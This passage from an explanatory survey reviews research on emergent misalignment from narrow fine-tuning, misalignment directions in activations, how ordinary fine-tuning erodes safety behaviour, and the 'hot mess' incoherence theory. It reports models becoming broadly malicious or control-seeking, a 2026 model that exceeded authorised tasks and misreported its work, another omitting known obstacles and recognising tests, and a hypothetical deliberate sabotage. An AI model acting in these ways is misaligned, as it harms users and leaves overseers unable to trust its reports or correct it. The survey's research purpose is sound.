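where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker one it could also score zero on the general questions, but misalignment reappeared when the researchers scaled up the whole change to the weights. The model had learned the broad behaviour after all, at a strength too low to show.

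So a narrow solution exists, and the same kind of model can represent it. Soligo and colleagues compared it with the broad solution in three versions of the experiment. One version trained a rank-1 adapter, another a rank-32 adapter, and the third a single vector added to the activations.

| | Broad solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to medical questions | About 60% | Up to 65% |
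| Misaligned answers to general questions | About 40% | 0% |
| Size of the change at which it fits best | Smaller | Usually larger |
| Lowest error on the medical training data | Lower | Higher |
| Effect of random noise on that error | Smaller | Larger |

To measure size, they multiplied each finished update by a range of factors and recorded the error on the training data at each. To measure stability, they replaced an update x with

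x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y,

where y is random noise at right angles to x, and increased ε. The error rose faster for the narrow solution at every noise level. In a final test they took a narrow model, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data. It became broadly misaligned.

### Why training leaves the narrow solution

A small linear model shows how training can favour the broad solution simply because it requires a smaller change to the weights. Let a model's harmfulness be 3g + m on medical questions and 3g on all others, where g and m are trained weights that start at 0. The factor of 3 represents a general concept of harm that pretraining has made easy to activate. The training examples require only a harmfulness of 1 on medical questions. The narrow solution, g = 0 and m = 1, is at a distance of 1 from the start, while the broad solution, g = 1/3 and m = 0, is at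 a distance of 1/3. Gradient descent ends at the closest exact fit, g = 0.3 and m = 0.1, which gives a harmfulness of 0.9 on all other questions.

But this model would stay at the narrow solution if it started there, because that solution fits the data perfectly. Real models moved away from it, so distance from the starting point cannot be the whole explanation. The broad solution also fits the medical data better, which is odd, since being honest about finance should not make a model fit the medical data any worse.

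In an online discussion of the result, one of the researchers offered a possible reason. A narrow model needs some internal test for whether a question is medical, and the test may occasionally fail. The training loss for a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so rare failures are expensive. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer in the data a probability of 90% when its test works and 1% when it fails, which happens on 2% of the questions. Its average loss is

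0.98 × 0.105 + 0.02 × 4.605 ≈ 0.195.

A broad model that always assigns the bad answer a probability of 85% has a loss of only 0.163, although its average probability is lower (85% compared with 88%).

A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming malicious about everything else. Nobody has yet tested the explanation. The commenter suggested instead that a simpler behaviour has fewer parts that can be badly tuned, so training reaches a good version of it sooner.

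Another commenter noted that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under an instruction to be subtly misaligned, and suggested that a model may learn this short instruction more easily than the same instruction with a condition attached. That may contribute, but the effect doesn't require such data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used answers that people had written to chemistry questions on an internet forum. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers also did, but to a lesser degree.

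These results are hard to reconcile with a random choice among the behaviours that fit the data, and the number of such behaviours had no visible influence on them. Suppose a model could behave well or badly in each of 12 fields independently. If the data show bad behaviour only in medicine, the other 11 fields are open, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns fit. A random pick would usually be bad in about half of the other fields, and would be bad in all of them only once in 2,048 times. But models of many sizes moved towards behaving badly in every field, and a model that researchers had forced into another pattern went back to this one.

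This gives little reason for optimism, because a developer who wanted the model to imitate the medical data and otherwise stay the same would not have got that result. Training in fewer dimensions would not have helped either, because the broad, unintended solution needed the smaller change. A single vector of 5,120 numbers was enough to produce it in a model with 14 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) likewise notes that the effect persists down to a single rank-1 adapter.

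Models can learn the intended skill before they become misaligned, so stopping training early can help. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps during training on insecure code. In one DeepSeek run of 40 steps, the model had acquired 93% of the coding skill by step 8 without becoming measurably more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. Across the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last copy saved before it was detected also had 93% of the skill on average. Stopping early was less effective in medical training, where it prevented a broader loss of truthfulness in 67% of cases. These results fit the finding that the broad solution has the lower loss, because training may pass close to a narrow solution first and then move towards the broad one as it reduces the remaining error. But developers can only stop in time if they have a test for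 the behaviour they want to avoid.

### Is there one direction for misalignment?

Soligo and colleagues traced the broad solution to a direction in activation space, the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. Adding this direction to a normal model's activations caused misalignment, and removing it from a misaligned model's activations largely restored good behaviour. The same direction also worked on models trained on other data sets. Directions from different models were very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular).

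Soligo and colleagues also measured how much a change of a given size along each solution alters a model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text, and found that the broad solution alters them more. This suggests that the model often uses a concept of general malice, perhaps because so much writing contains villains, though they did no pretraining experiments to check where the concept comes from.

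Li and colleagues found that the shared direction depends on the data having a similar form. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models from two families, Olmo and Qwen, and rewrote some data sets as programming tasks without changing their content. For example, bad medical advice became code that returns the wrong advice.

| Pair of fine-tuning data sets | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice (Olmo) | 0.77 |
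| Medical advice and insecure code (Olmo) | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes (Qwen) | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and medical advice as code (Qwen) | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code (Qwen) | −0.12 |

Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A developer who monitored only one direction could thus miss other forms of misalignment.

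According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those fine-tuned on incorrect advice recommend harmful things directly. This difference is hard to explain with the rival theory in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that narrow fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier alignment training, because we would expect models that only lost something to end up more alike. The theory has some support from Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more, but they caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it is still an open question which account is right, because each rests on different data, models and training methods, and nobody has tested them against each other.

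### What else the data teach

Fine-tuning examples have many features besides the one a researcher wants to study. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *An Emergent Mirage* how easily the other features distort the results. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model became misaligned in the first phase, as expected. In the second, about 40 safe examples were enough to undo this, and the return to risky advice then had little effect. A small amount of safe training appeared to both reverse misalignment and prevent it from returning.

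The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the risky advice misaligned the model again, and the rapid cure largely disappeared. They reproduced emergent misalignment but conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust it is. The same caution applies to claims that it is easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, reports that a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment, even when they came from a different field than the original bad ones. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other kinds of misalignment.

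Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights, which an earlier study had linked to the onset of misalignment. They saw one in the first phase, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and later phases had many turns with no clear relation to that change. They saw no strong sign of misalignment on a standard test with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mostly means harmful answers to harmless questions, so a developer who tested only whether the model refuses dangerous requests might miss it.

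The format of the data also has a large effect. Li and colleagues found that data in the form of code produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than data with the same content in the form of advice. Most of the test questions resemble requests for advice, so the difference in format may help explain why insecure code had so little effect on most of Schreiber and Goldstein's models.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. On the standard questions, misaligned answers almost vanished. But when the prompt included an instruction that resembled the coding data, the model again gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. The harmless conversations fit both "behave well" and "behave well unless the prompt looks like the old coding tasks", and this model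 ended up closer to the second. So training does not always favour the behaviour without exceptions. The result also depends on the model's starting point, and the coding data had already changed this model before it saw the harmless conversations.

One criticism is that narrow data sets are a poor model of real training. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that experimenters should mix in ordinary data to make such studies realistic. This is fair, since few developers would train only on bad medical advice. But Soligo and colleagues still found broad misalignment when five sixths of the examples were good advice from other fields, and OpenAI's researchers found it when a quarter of the examples in a single field were harmful. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* also mentions an experiment with no harmful data, in which a model trained on outdated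 names for birds changed in ways that went beyond birds, as if it had taken on another identity.

### Can researchers predict which behaviour a model will learn?

If the choice among fits is systematic, some of it should be predictable before training. Li and colleagues collected 822 prompts from real conversations that a malicious model could answer harmfully. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations were from their average on the fine-tuning prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answers tended to be. Over 12 combinations of models and data, the rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

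This correlation makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer that gave the best result. The correlation for single prompts would probably be weaker. Distance also did not predict the effect of adding random fragments of text to the end of a question, which changed the answers considerably but barely changed the question's meaning. They had more success with a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own answers, but this requires training the model first.

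Still, the decline in harm with distance is informative, because a general change of character would not produce it. When Li and colleagues instructed four original models to be evil, the average rating was 50 out of 100, compared with 28 for models fine-tuned on insecure code. But harm from the instructed models did not consistently decline with distance, and in two of the four it was either unrelated to distance or rose with it. So "malicious in general" is too crude a description of what fine-tuning teaches, because the misbehaviour extends far beyond the training data but weakens with distance from it.

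Zhang and colleagues predicted the score that the fine-tuned model's answer to each test question would receive. They measured the original model's activations for each question along 150 random directions and fitted a simple formula from these measurements to the scores. On questions not used in the fitting, the formula accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in scores, and its typical error was 3 to 7.5 points lower than that of always guessing the average. Activations from the model before any instruction training also worked. How a model will misbehave therefore depends partly on the model before fine-tuning and partly on the fine-tuning data, since different data sets affect different questions.

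They also searched for a narrow solution without a penalty. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the step size rose and fell during training, hoping some runs would reach a different solution. As they added test questions, the apparent differences between runs shrank, and they found no run with clearly better general behaviour at an equal or lower training loss. The search covered one model and one data set. Together with the medical advice experiments, it suggests that developers can't count on chance variation between runs to find the narrow solution.

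These findings don't provide a theory of which behaviour a model will learn. Soligo and colleagues say that their measures of size and stability lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't used them to predict the results of new experiments. They don't consider emergent misalignment especially worrying, because it is obvious and involves no deception, and they worry more about other unexpected generalisations that nobody has noticed yet.

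### Does good behaviour spread as well?

Some direct evidence now supports the hope for "emergent alignment". In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 answers to harmful requests. A larger model wrote the second set by revising harmful answers to follow a short constitution. They used four constitutions, based on consequentialism (judging actions by their results), duty, virtue, and subordination to humans.

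The "broad" models were trained on harmful requests of all kinds. Each "narrow" model was trained on 500 requests from a single category, either harassment or illegal acts. The researchers removed all harassment examples that involved weapons and all illegal-acts examples that involved misinformation, to test the models on a category absent from the training data. Under all four constitutions, the narrow models were significantly safer than the original model, both on a general safety test and on the removed category.

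The models may have learned to decline anything that sounds harmful. That is most of what one wants for a safety test, and the 500 helpful answers discouraged refusing everything. But the constitutions affected more than refusals. Models that had seen only one category of harmful request also tended to endorse the moral views of their constitution. For example, one trained on consequentialist answers agreed with consequentialist statements significantly more than with statements about duty, even though its training included no such statements.

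The four constitutions did not generalise equally well, and those that gave the safest models after broad training did not always do so after narrow training. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that a moral outlook generalises best when pretraining has left the model with a clear and coherent picture of someone who holds it. If so, developers who compare two sets of principles only on familiar kinds of requests may choose the one that does worse on unfamiliar ones.

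This experiment is the best support so far for the view that a little feedback can shape behaviour well beyond the examples given. However, it covers only one small model, and the researchers had removed the most important ambiguity, because all 500 safety answers were meant to be good. Real feedback contains mistakes and rewards some bad answers. The same tendency to generalise that extended 500 answers about harassment to other kinds of harm also spread bad medical advice to other subjects, even when that advice made up only a sixth of the data.

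## Does trained behaviour hold under further training and in use?

Developers usually keep training a model after it has learned to behave safely, for example on mathematics or code, and customers may fine-tune it on their own data. Each round changes the parameters, so even good behaviour that had generalised well could be lost. The risk depends partly on how often later updates interfere with earlier ones, which at first seems rare in a model with many dimensions.

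### Why later training should miss the safety directions

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. To see why, choose coordinates so that the first direction is the first axis. If the second direction has length 1, the squares of its D coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/D. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is just the first coordinate, so its typical size is

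1/√D.

This is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. In a model with 7.6 billion parameters it is about 0.00001, so the angle is within a thousandth of a degree of 90°.

Suppose that safe behaviour in a model with 7.6 billion parameters depends on 1,000 directions. On average, those directions account for 1,000/7.6 billion of a random update's squared length, so the update moves the model along them by only about 1/2,800 of its total length. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this argument in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, then explain why they consider it falsely reassuring.

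Its weak point is that real updates aren't random. In a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, each example's update is the product of its error signal and its input activation. The cosine between two examples' updates is therefore the cosine between their error signals times the cosine between their activations. If these are 0.5 and 0.9, the updates have a cosine of 0.45, however many weights the table holds. Two random updates to a table of 16 million weights would have a cosine of about 0.00025.

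Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the data are harmless and the user has no bad intent. Springer and colleagues recount a study in which Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused far fewer harmful requests within five steps of training on ordinary instructions. They also describe a study in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect. Safety does seem to depend heavily on a small part of the model, but ordinary training still affects that part.

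### How curvature can bend the path

Direct overlap between updates would be enough to explain such failures. Springer and colleagues study a less obvious case, in which the first update has almost no component along the safety directions but training still drifts into them.

A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let a be a weight for mathematics and b a weight for safety, both starting at 0. The fine-tuning loss is −a + ab, and moving b away from 0 causes damage of 50b². At the start, raising a lowers the loss and changing b has no effect on it, so the first update is exactly at right angles to the safety direction. But as soon as a is positive, lowering b also lowers the loss. After a training time t (the number of steps times the step size), a is about t and b is about −t²/2. The damage is then about 12.5t⁴, so each doubling of the training time multiplies it by 16, from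 0.00125 at t = 0.1 to 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4.

In general, if g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, then for small t

change in weights = −tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³.

Even if g has no component along the safety directions, Hg may have one. Springer and colleagues define the safety directions as those in which a small movement changes the model's safe answers most. They then state three conditions:

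- A few directions account for nearly all of this sensitivity, and in each of them it is at least λ.
- The component of g along these directions is at most a small number ε.
- The component of Hg along them, weighted by sensitivity, is at least γ.

They conclude that damage from curvature grows early in training at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴, whereas damage from direct overlap would grow like t². The t⁴ curve is flatter at first and steeper later. If both kinds of damage reach the same level at t = 1, then at t = 0.1 direct overlap has done 1% of that damage and curvature only 0.01%, so a developer who checked early would see almost nothing wrong.

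However, the proof has a gap. It approximates the damage by a quadratic formula whose error can be as large as the cube of the distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the error can be of order t³, which for small t is larger than t⁴ (0.001 against 0.0001 at t = 0.1). The guaranteed minimum can therefore be negative early in training, when the law is supposed to hold. The two-weight model avoids this problem only because its damage is exactly quadratic.

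The third condition is also an assumption about the model, although the paper calls the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" once all three hold. If Hg were a random vector, it would be nearly at right angles to the safety directions, for the same reason as g. So the theory replaces the assumption that updates miss these directions with the assumption that the curvature term Hg does not miss them, and only measurements can show which is right.

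### What the measurements show

Springer and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. To check the first condition, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. But under the paper's formula, 100 gradients can yield at most 100 sensitive directions, so part of this result follows from the sample size alone.

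They then fine-tuned both models on seven data sets, either adjusting all the weights or using a low-rank adapter. A judge model rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, adapter | Llama, all weights | Llama, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
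| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 instructions picked to break safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

A hundred school mathematics problems made the Qwen model far more harmful, which random updates in 1.7 billion dimensions would almost never do. But the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is wrong for the Llama model with an adapter, whose score stayed the same after the mathematics problems and the summaries. Nor do adapters reliably protect a model, since risky financial advice did more harm through an adapter than through full fine-tuning. (The adapters trained for three passes over the data and the full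 models for one, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.)

The main test used an overlap score, which measures how far the change in weights goes along the safety directions. In full fine-tuning, the score was mostly higher for the data sets that did more harm. It did not flag the 100 instructions picked to break safety, and with adapters it showed no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but it can only be computed from the weights after fine-tuning. It also measures only the overall change in weights, so it cannot distinguish drift caused by curvature from direct overlap. The researchers did not measure γ, which they call computationally prohibitive, or test whether damage grows like t⁴. The experiments are good evidence that harmless data can disturb safety behaviour, but only weak evidence that curvature is the reason.

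### Do models return to their pretrained behaviour?

Fine-tuning may also undo safety training because the model tends to go back to what it learned before that training, a tendency that Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so they study how adding a little new data affects the model's compression of earlier data. According to their theorem, compression of each earlier data set worsens in inverse proportion to the set's size. If there were 1,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, compression would worsen on the order of 1,000 times as much for the alignment data as for the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

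The experiments matter more than the theorem because the theorem makes two simplifying assumptions. It treats the model as if it had trained on all the data together, but developers train in stages, and the latest stage usually has the most influence. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution of the data, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

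In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three data sets and saved copies after each third of the training. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. But the loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so a lower loss doesn't prove that a model moves back to an earlier state more easily than forward to a later one.

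Ji and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more good examples started out better, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret this as the models coming close to their pretrained behaviour. The models may also have come close to the behaviour in the bad examples, since they were trained on it directly.

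Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was also steeper in the larger ones. Among copies of one small model, it was steeper in those that had seen more pretraining data. The near-orthogonality argument, that extra dimensions protect earlier training, applies only to unrelated updates. These updates were aimed at the trained behaviour, so the argument gives no reason to expect larger models to hold up better here.

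*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this work and attributes the return to pretrained behaviour mainly to examples that produce large gradients because their answers differ greatly from what the aligned model would have predicted. This may help explain why two harmless data sets of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. A return to pretrained behaviour can't fully explain the damage, though, since emergent misalignment can make a model actively malicious.

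### Projecting updates away from protected directions

If developers know which directions matter, they can remove them from each update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this to protect general abilities during safety training. They compute gradients on small sets of examples for abilities such as reasoning and truthfulness, and store the directions these gradients span as columns of length 1, at right angles to each other, in a table U. Each safety gradient g then becomes

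g − U(Uᵀg).

If the only protected direction is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (3, 4), the method uses (0, 4) for the update instead. A small enough step then leaves the protected ability almost unchanged. The method recomputes the protected directions at regular intervals because they shift during training.

When supervised fine-tuning was followed by direct preference optimisation, projection raised the average gain across tests of safety and general ability from 33.98% to 42.74% for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and from 19.74% to 32.98% for a Llama model with 8 billion. These improvements also count against the idea that updates are random. If the safety gradients had been random, a handful of directions would have contained only about a billionth of their squared length, and removing that part would have made no difference. The protected directions must therefore have contained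 a substantial part of the gradients.

Protecting safety during later fine-tuning is the opposite task, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. The experiment by Ponkshe and colleagues is closer to this task, and in it removing candidate safety directions also reduced the gain in mathematics. Sun and colleagues claim only a first-order guarantee, so curvature can still cause damage over many steps. In the two-weight model, removing the b component from every step would keep b at 0, but removing it from only the first step would have no effect. Springer and colleagues likewise object mainly to fixed projections, because the sensitive directions rotate as the weights change.

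### Frontier models in 2026

Recent work on larger models shows that training can readily improve behaviour but that the result remains uncertain. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip to improve a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly lowered the model's general ability.

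The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each feedback score combined three to five tests and was zero unless results improved on all of them. When the agents optimised a single test instead, the improvement did not generalise, evidently because one test left room for shortcuts that several together ruled out.

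Because reducing one failure can worsen another, Chen and colleagues also had an agent running the slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 against all ten failures at once. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after its full training. However, the early version had already learned from some alignment data, and the agent had optimised performance on the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier models go through.

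A newer model can behave worse than its predecessor, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI still had to investigate the cause of the regression. One possible explanation is that rewards for finished tasks fit both "persist within the limits" and "persist regardless of the limits". A change in the training data or interference with earlier safety training could also have caused it.

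OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI also found that the model resisted jailbreaks less well, and adjusted its refusals in response. The model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results harder to interpret. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This restriction limits what a model can do regardless of what it learned in training.

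A few thousand examples can noticeably improve a frontier model's measured behaviour, so feedback can work despite the model's vast number of parameters. The regression in GPT-6.1 Astra shows that good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the next, even if each round of training uses few effective dimensions. But neither case isolates the effect of dimension, because data, rewards and training methods may all change between versions, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how many directions their training used. An experiment could isolate it by giving copies of one safety-trained model the same further training with different numbers of adjustable directions, then comparing how much safe behaviour remained once all the copies had learned the new task equally well.

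## Does high dimension also make coherent unintended goals hard to learn?

An unintended goal would be most dangerous if a model pursued it consistently, as a schemer would pursue its own long-term goal. But if the intended goal is hard to learn because the space of behaviours is so large, any other particular goal should be hard to learn for the same reason. A model that misses the intended goal might then have no stable goal at all.

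### The hot mess theory

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein defends this view in a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, because acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. He observes that many fears about superintelligent AI instead assume it will be "supercoherent", pursuing one goal more consistently than any person or institution does.

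To test it, Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 scientists he knew to help with a survey, which he treats as a pilot experiment. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence. Within each category, the more intelligent entries tended to rank as less coherent. But the coherence rankings differed widely from person to person, and he notes that people may call behaviour incoherent just because they don't understand its purpose.

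Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, put the argument in mathematical terms in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They describe a language model as a dynamical system, meaning that its current state determines what it is likely to do next. Each fragment of text changes the state, so a long answer traces a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. To act as an optimiser, the model has to get closer to some goal along this path. They claim that the number of constraints needed for steady progress often grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, and that the systems that optimise a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems.

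They prove neither claim, but an exponential number of constraints could arise if we divide the space into cells and require progress in each one. With ten intervals per dimension, a space with 4 dimensions has 10,000 cells, and one with 100 dimensions has 10^100.

But many constraints can be easy to satisfy together. Suppose a system's state x changes by the rule

x ← x − η(x − g),

where g is the goal and η is the share of the remaining distance that each step covers. With η = 0.1, the distance to g shrinks by 10% per step from any starting point and in any number of dimensions, so this one rule satisfies all 10^100 constraints. Here η makes progress steady and g determines where it leads, and a system with the wrong g progresses just as steadily. If real models were similar, training that taught them to pursue intended goals steadily would also make them better at pursuing unintended ones.

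The argument from measure zero doesn't establish that few systems have a coherent goal, even if optimisers of each fixed loss are vanishingly rare. Among systems that follow the rule with η = 0.1, those that aim at one given point have measure zero, but every system aims at some point, just as a line has length although each of its points has none. Some other systems have no coherent goal, such as those that circle forever, but the paper doesn't estimate how common they are.

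Training can still find a property that has measure zero, as Yao's argument about safe networks also showed. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that systems that write grammatical English have measure zero too. It adds that AI companies are already putting considerable effort into models that can solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replies that the comparison with English supports his point, because almost every interesting property takes hard work to train. He also argues that the companies are working to reduce the total error, not to change whether the remaining errors are consistent or random. His prediction is therefore about what failures will look like, not whether models will get better at pursuing goals.

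### Splitting errors into bias and variance

To measure this, Hägele and colleagues gave the same model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much the results differ from run to run. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time. For programming tasks, the result is a list of the tests that the model's code passes. If the code passes a test in a fraction q of runs, the error on that test is 1 − q, of which (1 − q)² is bias² and q(1 − q) is variance. The table applies these formulas to a task with two tests.

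| Runs that pass each test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% and 90% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.9 |

The measure distinguishes a model that fails either test at random from one that always fails the same test. But the last row shows that a rare failure counts as incoherent even if it always takes the same form. If a model deliberately sabotaged the same feature in one run out of ten, its incoherence on the test of that feature would be 90%.

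In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agrees that "incoherence" was a confusing name for what they study and suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The researcher also accepts that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

The study covered the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters, all available in summer 2025. The models answered difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers also tested models on 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They collected at least 30 answers per question or task.

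### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The firmest finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions, which held across all the tasks and models the researchers measured. One commenter calls this trivially obvious because harder tasks take longer and lead to more mistakes, but making more mistakes doesn't necessarily raise incoherence. In the formula for a single test, incoherence equals q, so it falls as the model fails more often.

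Hägele and colleagues also controlled for difficulty. For each science question, they compared the answers that took longer than the median with those that took less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the answers that took longer were much more incoherent. They found the same result on the programming tasks when they split the runs by number of actions.

This doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long answer may instead be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

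Averaging several answers made the errors more consistent. For o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If a model starts with a bias² of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its incoherence (variance's share of the error) is 75%. Averaging 32 answers would lower this to about 9%. An agent acting in the world often can't average its actions in this way, because it can't undo them and try again.

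### Does size make models more coherent?

Incoherence did not change consistently with model size. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance, though this rise was noisy. Gemma 3 models also became more incoherent with size on the hardest general knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not. According to the critical forum post, Gemma 3's incoherence fell with size in the other four difficulty groups. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

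These results support the researchers' conclusion that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate inconsistent errors, but they don't confirm the 2023 theory that greater intelligence generally makes behaviour less coherent.

A synthetic experiment gave a clearer pattern. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser that moves downhill on the function

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

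which is shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at b. The space had four dimensions, and the bowl curved 50 times as strongly in one direction as in another. The optimiser produced 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each, and the transformers learned to predict each step as a string of digits. They had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. The researchers then let each transformer take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

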